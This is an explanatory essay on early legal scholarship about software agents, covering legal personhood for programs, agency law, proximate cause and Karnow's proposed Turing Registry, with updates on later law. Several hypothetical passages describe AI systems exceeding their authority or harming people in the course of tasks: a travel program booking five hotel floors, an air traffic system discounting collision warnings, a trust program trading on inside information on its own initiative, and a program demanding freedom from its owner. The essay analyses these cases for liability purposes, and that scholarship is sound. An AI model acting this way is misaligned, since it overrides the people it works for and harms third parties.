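# Software as a legal agent: the early work of Solum, Karnow and Kerr (1992–1999)

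## What the three authors asked, and the law they started from

A software agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user and makes some decisions without instructions. People use such programs to search, buy, sell and negotiate. But most legal rules about promises, debts and injuries assume that a human, or a company run by humans, is involved at each step. In the 1990s, three North American lawyers worked out what happens to those rules when no person reviews what the program does.

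One example raises all three of their questions. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Curtis Karnow (1996) imagined a travel program with access to its owner's phone calls and calendar. The program matches several calls to Los Angeles numbers with a trip planned for Friday, then books a flight and perhaps a hotel room. Karnow also imagined a travel program going wrong by blocking out five floors of a hotel over Christmas "just to play it safe". Suppose the hotel turns other guests away, and the user, who needed one room, first hears of the booking when the bill arrives.

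The hotel wants its money, but it is not obvious who owes it. A company can owe money without being a human being, so perhaps a program could too. Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether a program could ever be a legal person, as a company is. If it cannot, someone behind the program may have caused the loss. Karnow asked whether that was the user, the programmer, the people who run the hotel's reservation system, or nobody in particular. Ian Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, asked whether the booking, which looks like a contract, binds a user who never saw it.

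Solum, then a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, was less interested in reforming the law than in using it to clarify the long philosophical dispute over whether a machine could think. He restated the dispute as a case for a judge to decide, hoping to find out which of the philosophers' claims made any practical difference. He called his aim modest and said that no existing program was capable enough to justify a serious judicial inquiry. Karnow, a former federal prosecutor, was a partner in a San Francisco firm that specialised in intellectual property and computer law. He presented a summary of his paper at DEFCON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, in August 1995. He expected lawsuits over software agents and thought the courts would handle them badly. Kerr held posts in law and philosophy at the University of Western Ontario and wrote for legislators. The Uniform Law Conference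 of Canada, which drafts model legislation, paid for part of his project, and he criticised its draft on electronic commerce, among other texts.

The three articles answer different questions. A court could hold that the booking binds the user without asking who caused what. It could also find that there is no contract, and someone would still have to bear the hotel's loss. In 1994 Karnow had outlined a way to treat "electronic personalities" as legal entities, but in the 1996 article he remarked that it did not solve the problem of causation. Kerr conceded that Karnow's remedy, a registry that would certify programs and compensate victims, had more to do with negligence than with contracts. The questions do overlap in one place, since a program that was a legal person might itself be a party to the booking, a solution Kerr considered and rejected.

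Solum credited the idea of giving computers a legal status to Christopher Stone, whose 1972 essay *Should Trees Have Standing?* proposed legal rights for natural objects and asked in a footnote whether the same analysis might suit computers. A few months after Solum's article, Leon Wein of Brooklyn Law School argued in *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (1992) that unattended machines might already be acquiring duties. He began with cash machines. In a 1980 case, a woman sued Citibank over $800 that, according to its computer, she had withdrawn on two afternoons. Her employer confirmed that she had been in the office, and the judge believed her. Wein argued more generally that if a machine stands in for a person, and the legal outcome differs from what it would have been with a person, then the machine counts to some degree as having duties. This inference is weak, because the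 bank had to pay in the Citibank case, and a difference in outcome may show only that courts hold the owners of machines to a different standard.

### The legal notions

A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties. The most familiar example is a company, which can own delivery vans and sue a customer who does not pay. Solum and Kerr both took the definition from the American jurist John Chipman Gray, whose more unusual examples included Roman temples, medieval church buildings, and ships, which a maritime court could find "guilty". Rights and duties vary from one kind of legal person to another, but a legal person can usually own property, sue and be sued. Being a legal person does not imply having a mind or moral standing. Solum pointed out that a company's constitutional right to free speech does not entail an equivalent moral right.

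An agent in law acts for someone else, the principal, and can change the principal's legal position by doing so. If a woman sends her brother to an auction to buy a car for her, she owes the price once his bid wins. The brother's power to bind her depends on his authority. Actual authority is whatever the principal has consented to. Apparent authority arises when the principal lets outsiders believe the agent has a power that she never gave him. Suppose a shop owner privately forbids her manager to order more than $1,000 of stock at a time, but a supplier who has filled the manager's larger orders for years doesn't know about the limit. The owner will still have to pay for the next large order. The rule behind this is called estoppel, and it prevents a person from denying an impression she created if others have relied on it and would be harmed by the denial.

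Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, without personal fault. In Wein's example, a driver making a delivery injures a pedestrian with the company truck. The employer is liable along with the driver, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The truck is not liable, just as a hammer is not liable when one man hits another with it. Wein traced the doctrine back to slavery. In early Roman law, an owner whose slave did damage had to surrender the slave to the victim; later the owner could pay money instead. Once free employees had replaced slaves, ownership no longer explained why the master should pay, and the justification became a policy of having someone who could afford it compensate the victim. Wein thought that automation had revived the older logic, because a machine is property, as the slave was, and does an employee's work.

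A cause in fact is an event without which the harm would not have happened. Every accident has many. When a thief knocks someone down with a stolen car, the causes in fact include the owner's leaving the keys in the ignition and even the building of the car. The proximate cause is the one (or the few) to which a court attaches liability, largely by asking what a reasonable person should have foreseen. Karnow, citing a California case, wrote that the careless owner is sometimes liable for the thief's accident. He also showed that the choice of cause depends on the setting. If someone lights a match and a factory burns down, the match is the obvious cause. But suppose the factory tests matches, and has safely tested billions of them in a fireproof room full of inert gas, until a mistake lets oxygen in. The leak then looks like the cause, although the match was just as necessary to the fire.

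A contract needs an offer, an acceptance and, in the traditional phrase, a meeting of minds. The owner of a vending machine offers a drink at a fixed price and the customer accepts by putting in the coins, so there is a contract even though the owner doesn't know that this sale took place. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have taken the other side's conduct for agreement, rather than trying to discover what anyone was thinking. This rule grew from the idea in a fifteenth-century English remark, quoted by Kerr, that "the Devil himself knows not the intent of a man". The vending machine fits the rule comfortably because its owner chose the drink and the price. The hotel booking fits less well because the user, though he set the program going, neither chose five floors nor knew of them.

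### Three meanings of "agent"

In computing, an agent is a kind of program, but Karnow and Kerr stressed different features. For Karnow, a software agent was distinguished by starting at one site and running at another, often without its user knowing where. Kerr emphasized that it works without oversight, and listed other traits from the computer science of the time, such as responding to changes in its surroundings and adjusting to a user's habits. Neither description has any legal content, so a program can fit both without having the power to commit anyone to anything.

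In agency law, an agent is someone whose acts count, within limits, as the principal's own. Legal writers saw early that the word "agent" could cause confusion, so they tended to write "electronic device" when they meant the program, as Kerr often did.

The drafters of electronic commerce statutes eventually abandoned this caution and adopted a third term, "electronic agent". In the Canadian draft of 1999, the term covers a program that starts or responds to a transaction, wholly or in part, without a human reviewing it at the time. According to the draft's notes, an electronic agent is "a tool, not an agent in law", and the law of agency does not apply.

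The term "electronic agent" in the Canadian draft does not imply that the user is a principal who escapes liability for whatever the program does beyond its authority. Readers of such a statute can easily draw that conclusion if they confuse the different meanings of "agent". Kerr wanted a rule that limited users' liability in roughly this way, but he saw that a legislature would have to enact it, since existing agency law applied only to legal persons.

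Karnow made a different slip when he wrote that people should not answer for the unforeseeable misbehaviour of a program, just as they do not answer for that of a "human agent". "Agent" here can only mean a person who acts, because the decision he cited concerned a mass murder at a McDonald's restaurant by a killer who did not work for McDonald's. The claim is doubtful for agents in the legal sense, since employers regularly pay for wrongs by their employees that they had no chance to prevent. Wein had used "legal agent" in another sense, for a machine that has duties of its own but no rights.

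### Software agents in the 1990s

The programs these authors could observe were modest. Expert systems imitated the reasoning of specialists on a narrow subject, and Solum mentioned examples from petroleum geology to law. Karnow put trained neural networks in the same class; some already assessed mortgage insurance or processed sonar signals. He found both kinds of system legally uninteresting because each did one job on data that people had prepared for it. In his example, if someone used a program for diagnosing car engines on a sick patient, it would be clear whom to sue.

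Other programs already moved money. Wall Street used software to determine when to buy and sell shares based on market conditions, a practice called program trading, and households could buy a program that paid their regular bills by modem. Solum combined the two into an imaginary program that manages a trust fund, his first test case for legal personhood.

By the mid-1990s, the Internet had created a new use for software agents in searching and filtering more information than any person could keep up with. New programming tools such as Telescript and Java let a program written on one computer run on another. At the MIT Media Lab, a program called Maxim tracked how its user dealt with email, predicted what the user would do next, and began to offer suggestions once its predictions were accurate enough.

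Shopping programs came next. BargainFinder, from the consulting firm Andersen, compared the prices of a given CD across several web shops. The University of Michigan's AuctionBot let people write their own programs to bid for them in auctions that could last for days. In Kasbah, an experimental market at the Media Lab, programs haggled with each other. A buyer set a desired price, a maximum price and a deadline, and chose an "anxious", "cool-headed" or "frugal" strategy. These raised the bid over time along a linear, quadratic or exponential curve respectively, so a frugal buyer's offer stayed low until late. In one trial, users got a pager message when their program struck a deal, and then had to carry out the exchange themselves. *Agent-Mediated Electronic Commerce*, a survey of the Media Lab's work by Moukas, Zacharia and colleagues (2000), also covers reputation systems and programs that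 negotiated on behalf of merchants.

Kasbah was a closed market whose participants had all accepted its rules in advance. Kerr expected legal problems to start on open networks, where programs would deal with strangers without common rules. Karnow's main example was an air traffic control system made up of countless cooperating programs from different sources. He acknowledged in a footnote that no such system was yet in operation.

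## Could a program be a legal person? Solum's two test cases

Solum wanted to clarify a dispute that centred on two thought experiments. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on any subject, and then guesses which is the person. A machine passes the Turing Test if it fools questioners about half the time. The philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 with the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand the messages. Searle concluded that a program, which also handles symbols only by their shape, cannot understand anything just by running, however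 good its answers are.

Solum noticed that the result of Turing's game has no practical consequences. He thought this invited philosophers to answer one strange hypothetical with another, so he wrote two court cases. They correspond to intelligence and will; Gray considered it a fiction to call something a "person" if it lacked either. In the trustee case, a court must find out whether a program can do a trustee's job. In the rights case, a program demands its freedom, and the court must find out whether the program is someone who can be free.

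### The program as trustee

In a trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another. The settlor creates the trust and writes its terms. The trustee holds legal title to the property and manages it, and the beneficiary receives the income or, eventually, the property itself. A grandmother might leave shares to her lawyer, as trustee, to pay for her grandson's education. If the lawyer invests carelessly, the grandson can sue.

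Solum imagined programs taking over this job in three stages. At first the program places orders for shares, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program follows the trust's terms. Then programs start to invest better than people do, and settlors instruct their trustees to follow the program's advice. The trustee now does little except sign documents and send the occasional lawsuit to her attorneys, so she can look after tens of thousands of trusts. Finally, a settlor names the program itself as trustee. This saves the human's fee and removes the risk that she will embezzle the money or lose it by overruling the program.

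Existing law didn't settle whether a court should allow a program to serve as trustee. A trustee need not be human, since governments and corporations can be trustees, but both act through humans. It didn't matter much that somebody would own the program, since shareholders own corporations. Solum thought the court should ask whether the program was competent, and he considered two objections.

The responsibility objection is that a careless trustee must pay for the loss, and a program has no money. Solum answered that the program could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. Karnow later made insurance the basis of a compensation scheme. But insurance may not be available for deliberate wrongdoing, and nobody can jail a program. Whether this disqualifies the program depends on what punishment is for. If the purpose is deterrence, a program incapable of stealing does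 not need to be deterred, and that incapacity is a reason to prefer it. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, punishing a trust program makes little sense, because only moral persons seem to deserve things. If the purpose is to teach the public to take a trustee's duties seriously, it is hard to see what people would learn from watching an official switch off a program.

The desert and educative theories might imply only that courts should not punish programs. Solum suspected that the problem also affects whether a program could be a legal person, because our idea of a competent adult includes the capacity to deserve blame. He left the question open, noting that criminal law already applies to corporations, though it is doubtful that they deserve punishment either.

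His reply about deterrence is weaker than it looks, because it assumes a program that pursues only the purposes of the trust. In a footnote, Solum admitted that a more intelligent program, which is the kind he ended up requiring, might break the law on its own initiative, for instance by collecting inside information from other programs and trading on it. Those trades would enrich the beneficiaries, so the program's loyalty to the trust would not prevent them.

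He got there through the judgment objection, that following rules, however elaborate, isn't the same as exercising judgment. One difficulty is that circumstances change. Solum took an example from the standard American summary of trust law, in which a will directs the trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and then, after a revolution, the new rulers refuse to pay. A court would tell the trustee to stop buying. Solum pictured the program buying more because the prices were low. The settlor could arrange for a human to take over when circumstances changed, but the program would still have to detect the change. That would require solving what AI researchers called the frame problem, roughly the problem of working out which facts matter in a new situation. Solum didn't predict whether they would solve it.

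A trustee must also be fair. Suppose a widow receives the income from a trust for life, and her children get the capital when she dies. She falls ill and needs more income, which the trustee can produce only with investments that grow more slowly. No formula determines how much the children should give up. A settlor can avoid the problem by having only one beneficiary, or by writing terms that require the trustee to refuse all such requests.

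Lawsuits are harder still, because the trustee must decide whether to settle and must notice when the lawyers are doing more work than the case is worth. Solum warned against overrating humans here, since human trustees often decide badly. He also suggested that the trust could end automatically if someone sued, that a human could stand in during the litigation, or that the terms could let the program rely on its lawyers' advice.

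With enough of these arrangements, a fairly unintelligent program could run a simple trust. But Solum could find no category of limited-purpose trustee in American law, so anyone allowed to administer the simplest trust may also administer the most complicated one. Before allowing programs to serve as trustees, a court would therefore need to know that at least some of them could cope with new situations, weigh beneficiaries' interests fairly and act sensibly as a client in litigation. A program that passed the full Turing Test would be more than good enough, because the questioner could ask it about the Russian bonds. A program might also fail the test because it answered questions about baseball badly, and still make a good trustee.

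The law could change to allow limited-purpose trustees, with a human in reserve for hard decisions. Solum thought it would be odd to call that human the real trustee if they had never had any contact with the trust, when the program might run thousands of trusts without ever calling for help. He compared this to a settlor appointing a friend as trustee, with someone else to take over if there is litigation. If there is none, the friend was the trustee throughout. If a human did have to step in, people would naturally say, "The AI was the trustee until June 7, then a human took over."

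This seems right about who did the work but less convincing about who is liable for it. The beneficiaries can sue the friend for anything he did before he stepped down, and he may have a house and savings to pay them from. If they have a claim against the program, they have to rely on an insurance policy.

### The program that claims rights

The other case is set further in the future, when programs manage factories and write best-selling romance novels, and people treat them in many ways as independent beings. One program claims to be a person, and a lawyer sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States.

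Benefits to humans might justify giving programs some rights. If programs had freedom of speech, for example, people might get more useful information. Solum put such reasons aside and asked whether a court should protect the program for its own sake.

The owner might reply that only humans can have constitutional rights. Corporations have some, but Solum gave this little weight, because a corporation's rights may only stand in for those of its shareholders. He did think that people who dealt with such programs daily could come to use the word "person" for more than humans. He admitted that he had no answer to someone who insists that morality covers only humans, just a strong intuition that the attitude resembled a slave owner's. He dealt more briefly with the fear that programs with rights might take over, writing that if they are dangerous, the solution is not to create them. That answer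 is too quick, because the case reaches court only after somebody has created one, when it matters a great deal whether a right to liberty would prevent the owner from switching it off.

The owner might also claim the program as the product of his own labour, an argument that draws on John Locke's theory of property. Solum pointed out that parents make children without owning them. The fact that programs are artificial doesn't seem to change this, since scientists who built a human being from raw chemicals surely wouldn't own the result. So the court must decide whether the program is a person before it can decide whether anyone can own it.

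The remaining objection is that the program, however well it imitates a person, lacks something essential. Solum considered six things it might lack. When discussing consciousness, he imagined a trial; his replies on the other five were shorter.

| What the program supposedly lacks | Solum's reply |
|---|---|
| A soul | In a society of many faiths, a court cannot rest its ruling on theology. The secular version, that the mind is a separate substance from the body, is too problematic to decide a case. |
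| Intentionality (its words are not about anything, which was Searle's point) | If people find it useful in daily life to treat programs as knowing and believing things, judges and juries will have little patience with the Chinese Room. |
| Feelings | Emotion may turn out to be a kind of computation, or it may depend on hormones. Research could settle this. Besides, *Star Trek*'s Mr Spock would be a person even without emotions. |
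| Interests | People disagree too deeply about what makes a life good for a court to adopt one view as its standard. |
| Free will | Human actions have causes too. An action is free if conscious reasoning causes it, and that could be true of a program's actions. |

Solum thought consciousness mattered because these rights presuppose a holder with ends of its own. If a program isn't aware of itself, its life cannot go well or badly from its own point of view, and there seems to be nothing for the rights to protect. But he saw no way to prove in advance that a machine could not be conscious. If consciousness arises from processes in the brain, and a computer can reproduce those processes, a computer might be conscious. So far, though, only brains have produced consciousness. Solum took this as a reason to presume that a program is not conscious, but he accepted that its behaviour could count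 as evidence against that presumption.

At the trial, the program testifies that it is conscious, though its owner would first object that it is an exhibit and not a witness. The owner's lawyer calls it a zombie, meaning something that acts as if it were aware but has no experience. The program's lawyer answers that nobody can directly observe a neighbour's mind either. We believe our neighbours are conscious because of what they do and say, and the program does and says the same things. Solum thought the jury could decide either way, but that jurors would be inclined to believe the program if they dealt every day with programs that behaved as only conscious humans do.

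The argument about the neighbour leaves out that she has a brain like ours, which is a reason to believe her apart from anything she says. Solum conceded something close to this when he wrote that behaviour is good evidence but can be rebutted. If scientists discovered how the brain produces consciousness, and it turned out that someone had built the program to display only the symptoms, the program should probably lose, however convincing its testimony. If both its behaviour and its inner workings resembled ours, the court would have very good reason to accept its claim.

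The point about testimony applies especially to today's language models. Solum said it would be easy to write a program that printed a demand for emancipation, and nobody would take that seriously. A language model learns to talk from vast amounts of text written by conscious people, so it could easily describe an inner life whether or not it had one.

The two cases therefore call for different evidence. Searle didn't deny that a program could pick better shares than a person, though he might deny that it understands a share price. The beneficiaries want competent management, which doesn't depend on whether the program has an inner life. In the rights case, competence is not enough, and the court must also consider questions such as whether the program is conscious.

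### Someone to blame, someone to reward

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, distinguished two reasons for making a program a legal person: to have someone to blame when things go wrong, and to have someone to reward when they go right. He complained that writers usually argue from usefulness, with corporations as their model, while quietly assuming that programs deserve the status because they are becoming more like us. He traced the habit of invoking the Turing Test in this debate back to Solum.

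Solum himself did not confuse the two cases. He argued from usefulness in the trustee case and expressly excluded it from the rights case. But the Turing Test appears as a yardstick in both, so a reader can easily confuse them.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Hundreds of AI experts objected in an open letter. Chesterman worried that the people now liable would have a reason to shift their risks onto the new person. This can happen even with respectable legal persons. The International Tin Council, which a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money when the price collapsed in 1985. Its creditors tried to collect from the member governments, but the English courts rejected their claims because the council was a legal person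 and the debts were its own.

Solum's article contains part of an answer. Because legal persons need not all have the same duties, a legislature could make insurance a condition of the status. A program without a policy could then not be a trustee. A beneficiary could still be left with a loss if it exceeded the policy limit or if the insurer refused to cover a deliberate wrong. Solum also said that the manufacturer of a faulty expert system may be liable for the damage, but he didn't say whether it would stay liable once the program had become a person. This gap worries Chesterman. Courts sometimes hold a corporation's owners liable, but only in limited circumstances.

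Chesterman also doubted that punishment required personhood. A fine would influence a program only if its designers had built it to maximise financial gain, and the authorities can recall a dangerous product or revoke a licence without convicting anyone. This seems to me the stronger objection to the trustee case, because it implies that personhood would add very little. Solum's settlor wanted lower fees and less embezzlement, and she could get most of that from a company that used the program and remained liable for it.

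The argument for having someone to reward has been no more successful. In 2019 Stephen Thaler filed patent applications in Britain, Europe and the United States that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The British patent office accepted that DABUS had created the inventions, but all three offices rejected the applications because an inventor had to be human. Thaler also lost a copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that American copyright law requires a human author.

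### The Turing Test and the law by 2026

Programs now pass Turing's game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a program at once, then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time.

Not much follows for either of Solum's cases. He had in mind a strong version of the test, in which a questioner could probe for a sense of fairness or a grasp of litigation. A current model can give a sensible answer about repudiated bonds, but a five-minute chat doesn't measure whether it could run a trust for forty years. In the rights case, Solum thought the question too serious for a parlour game to settle. He expected the test to come up only as evidence, with philosophers such as Searle testifying about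 what it meant. Failing because it had never baked a cake should not count against a program, but a failure showing that it had no awareness of its own ends would.

American legislators have begun to rule out legal personhood for software by statute. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes artificial intelligence, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy records a vote of 93 to 2 on the House version. The Tennessee House GOP (2026), in *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, cited companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and candidates who had tried to run chatbots for office.

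Corporations remain persons in Tennessee, according to another tracker, LegiPlex. A settlor there would have great difficulty naming a program as trustee but could still name a trust company and instruct it to follow the program's advice. The law thus blocks the last stage of Solum's story but still allows the one before it, in which the human already has almost nothing to do.

An Ohio bill would go further. According to Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, it would bar AI systems from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability. It would also declare them nonsentient by statute, whereas Solum would have left that question to evidence. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page. Fox News described a similar bill in Missouri and a 2022 measure in Idaho that reserves personhood for human beings. In September,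 James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* on a proposal that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability, which is closer to Chesterman's concern.

These state measures matter mainly for the trustee case. Solum's other case involves a claim under the federal Constitution, and a state legislature cannot decide who counts as a person under the Thirteenth Amendment.

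## Who caused the harm? Karnow's argument and the Turing Registry

Solum's settlor would at least know which program she had appointed, and it could carry insurance. Karnow worried about harm that nobody could pin on any one program. His subject was tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. A victim who sues in tort must show that the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the harm and also its proximate cause. Karnow thought that networks of software agents would make proximate cause unworkable. His argument has six steps:

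1. People use software agents because these programs make decisions that nobody worked out in advance. Rules strict enough to make them predictable would make them useless.
2. Some of the unexpected decisions will be destructive, or "pathological". This is certain to happen, but nobody can say when or how.
3. Such decisions arise from many programs acting on one another. The programs have many authors and keep changing.
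4. Courts choose the proximate cause largely by asking what type of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen.
5. Nobody could have foreseen the type of harm that such a network does, so no person is the proximate cause.
6. Blaming the programs doesn't help, because they cannot pay and no judge could separate one program's part from the rest.

The victim therefore has nobody to sue.

The idea that useful programs must sometimes go wrong came from Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose programs looked for analogies. The programs mostly gave sensible answers, but over many runs they occasionally produced a bizarre one. Hofstadter thought a program could find insightful paths only if it was free to follow crazy ones.

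Karnow added that testing could not remove the danger, and borrowed a calculation from Lauren Wiener's book *Digital Woes* (1993). A program with twenty commands, which can run in any order and repeat, has 20 possible sequences of one command, 400 of two, and 20^10, or about ten trillion, of ten. He wrote that testing the program at one test a second would take 300,000 years. That is roughly the time needed to test the sequences of ten commands (about 325,000 years), where his footnote stops. Sequences of twenty would take about 3 × 10^18 years. His mistake understates the difficulty of testing, but that difficulty proves less than he needed, because carmakers cannot test every possible journey either and are still liable when a badly designed brake fails.

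### Alef

Karnow imagined an air traffic control system called Alef. Its programs run in aircraft, satellites and control towers. Aircraft and radar manufacturers wrote some of them, pilots and controllers wrote others, and Alef produces new ones as it needs them. Because the mix of programs is always changing, Alef may send a flight by one route today and by another tomorrow.

In one of the failures Karnow described, Alef detects that collision warnings sound long before a collision is close, so it starts to discount them and guides traffic too close to obstacles. An airliner could then hit a hill even though the designers of the warning device had sensibly allowed a wide margin, the programs that reported the plane's height were accurate, and nobody had instructed Alef to guide planes near hills.

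The operators could forbid Alef to go below a fixed clearance. Karnow replied that they would know to do so only after the accident, and that enough rules of this kind would take away the flexibility they wanted Alef for. The first point is hard to accept in the case of the hill, because keeping aircraft away from the ground is a basic requirement of air traffic control, and Karnow himself supplied Alef with the federal aviation rules.

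American courts have sometimes helped victims who could not show which of several defendants had harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men fired in the victim's direction and one of them hit him. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff did not know which company had made the drug that injured her. The same court let her recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market, unless it could show that its product had not caused her injury.

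Karnow thought neither case would help Alef's victims. Both shift the burden of proving cause in fact, and courts have been reluctant to extend them, even to asbestos cases. With Alef, everyone may agree that a particular program was one of the causes in fact, but it is hard to find a reason to single it out. Also, both men in *Summers* had been careless, whereas each of Alef's programmers may have done a good job.

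### What does someone have to foresee?

The weakest step in Karnow's argument is his claim that nobody could foresee the type of harm. He correctly stated that the legal test is whether the type of harm was foreseeable, but two pages later he concluded only that Alef's "specific pathological judgment calls" were unforeseeable. A crash is an obvious type of harm for an air traffic control system to cause, even if the reasoning that led to it was strange.

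Abungu (2026) writes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A defendant can be liable even if the chain of events was peculiar. In one old railway case, a collision derailed an engine and sent it round a circular track until it crashed again and hurt a passenger. The court called the injury foreseeable. Other claims have failed because the chain of events was too unexpected, so the outcome depends heavily on how broadly the court describes the harm. Abungu cites Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who want a broad description in AI cases, and others who doubt that judges will agree on one.

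Some harms are surprising even when described broadly. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave an example in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars, Thinking Machines Will Test Limits Of Tort Law*. A self-driving hybrid car learns that it runs most efficiently when it starts each day with a full battery. One night its owners forget to plug it in, so it runs its petrol engine to recharge. In a closed garage, the exhaust could kill the people in the house. People expect self-driving cars to crash sometimes, but few would expect one to poison its owners. This example supports Karnow's argument better than Alef does, though a designer who lets a car start its own engine should perhaps foresee that it might do so in a closed garage.

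Abungu also uses Karnow's starting point to argue against him. If developers choose opaque and independent programs because they perform better, the unpredictability is their own doing, and it would be unfair to let them use it as a defence. Some states use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Abungu wants courts there to accept in advance that autonomous systems may injure people through malfunction, misuse or a conflict with human intentions. Juries would still consider the particular accident when deciding on carelessness and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the hotel with five empty floors. It also fits a company that built a whole system better than someone who wrote one small part of Alef.

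Karnow later became less categorical. In 1996 he wrote that proximate cause analysis "will not work". Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, called negligence and strict liability "likely insufficient" to reach the companies that sell or use autonomous robots. He ended the chapter by speculating about how tort law might come to cover robots and how its tests would change as a result. His 1996 article had already given an example of liability expanding, in that bars were once not liable for drunks they watched drive away, and now may be. As people learn how programs go wrong, more of the harm becomes foreseeable.

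### Too many causes

Karnow's point about many authors is stronger, but he overstated it too. Courts do not always have to separate one cause from another. One of his own examples is a drowning in which the victim couldn't swim, one person failed to supervise, another failed to call for help and a third kicked the victim into the water. He noted that any or all of them might be liable.

Karnow's example from real computers also supports his argument less than it appears to. In 1995 a chip that controlled hard drives worked well with most operating systems but corrupted data under IBM's OS/2 Warp. Karnow wrote that no reasonable person would have predicted this. But he reports in a footnote that the flaw became known in 1994 and that a software patch corrected it until the new version of OS/2 disabled the patch. A court could reasonably ask why the new version did so.

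Tracing a cause is easiest when one operator runs everything. If a company's program broke into an outside system because someone had left a test connected to the internet, the company could probably find the mistake in its own records. Reconstructing what happened across a network with thousands of owners would be much harder.

When several parties share the blame, the law may let the victim collect full damages from the richest one. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, accepted that this works when a large company or a government is among them. He feared that manufacturers would respond by preventing customers from modifying their products, which would hurt hobbyists and open-source programmers.

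### Paying for someone else's wrong

Karnow wrote only one sentence about vicarious liability, saying that it raises the same issues as any other tort claim, except that the person who pays is not the one who was negligent. He was right that the employee must have committed a wrong, but the employer need not have foreseen it.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, illustrates this with a 1968 case. A drunken member of the US Coast Guard turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, for no apparent reason, and the ship inside fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay, even though nobody could have predicted what he would do, because drunken sailors crossing the dock were part of the business of running ships. If he had broken something in the street on his way back, the government would not have been liable.

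A similar rule for software would spare the hotel from having to show that anyone foresaw the booking. But a program cannot commit a wrong, because only legal persons have duties. Huberman proposed judging the program's outward behaviour by the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job. The user or distributor who deployed the program would be liable for its failures, without the program becoming a legal person. A human assistant who reserved five floors for one traveller would have been careless, so the hotel would have a claim.

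Asaro noted that an employer is not liable if a driver borrows the delivery truck to visit a friend, which lawyers call a frolic. The five floors don't look like a frolic, because the program was still searching for a room for its user. It is less clear what would count as a frolic for a program, since it has no personal business.

In the Alef case, the natural defendant is whoever decided to hand control of the airspace to the software. Karnow would answer that no operator can know what the whole network is doing. But an employer can be liable without knowing what every employee is doing, so this part of his argument fails if the law accepts Huberman's analogy.

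Strict liability is another way to avoid having to prove fault. The keeper of a tiger is liable for any harm it does, however careful he was. *Just Strict Liability* defends liability without traditional fault for people who delegate certain tasks to inanimate instruments, which cannot take care. Huberman thought wild animals a poor comparison, because self-driving cars may turn out to be safer than human drivers, and Asaro feared that such a rule would keep useful programs off the market. Karnow observed only that strict liability still requires a cause in fact, which his own remedy also requires.

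### The Turing Registry

Karnow wanted a remedy that would keep most disputes out of court. He took its name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*.

The developer of a travel program submits it to the Registry, which assesses how likely it is to deal with programs outside the travel business, whether it contains a virus, whether it obeys remote instructions, and what it can decide alone. The Registry then sets a premium, which rises with the program's intelligence, because a program that can handle many situations can also go wrong in many. The premium would be very high for a program that could reach the controls of a nuclear power plant. Once the developer has paid, the Registry puts an encrypted certificate in the program. Airlines and hotels turn away programs without one, which gives developers a reason to apply even if no law requires it. If the program later blocks out five floors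 of a hotel over Christmas, the Registry pays for the hotel's loss, provided only that a certified program was a cause in fact of it.

Invented figures show how the premium might work. Suppose the Registry certifies 10,000 travel programs and expects one in 500 to cause a loss each year, at an average of $20,000. That is 20 claims totaling $400,000, or $40 per program. Adding 25% ($10) for running costs and reserves brings the premium to $50. A more capable program that can also negotiate for large groups might have a one in 100 chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss. Its expected annual loss is $1,000, so with the same 25% added, its premium is $1,250.

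The Registry would thus put a price on harm that, according to Karnow, nobody could foresee. The two can be consistent, since an insurer might know from past claims that 20 programs will cause losses next year without knowing what the losses will be. But Karnow's Registry looks at what each program can do. If it charges more for a program because the program can reach a power grid, it has foreseen a power cut, and the developer who pays the premium can foresee one too.

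The Registry would still be useful if the harm were foreseeable. A developer is negligent only if she also failed to take reasonable care, and even a careful developer's program can do damage. The victim would then lose a negligence suit, but the Registry would pay. This is a better argument for the Registry than Karnow's own, because it doesn't require cause and effect to break down.

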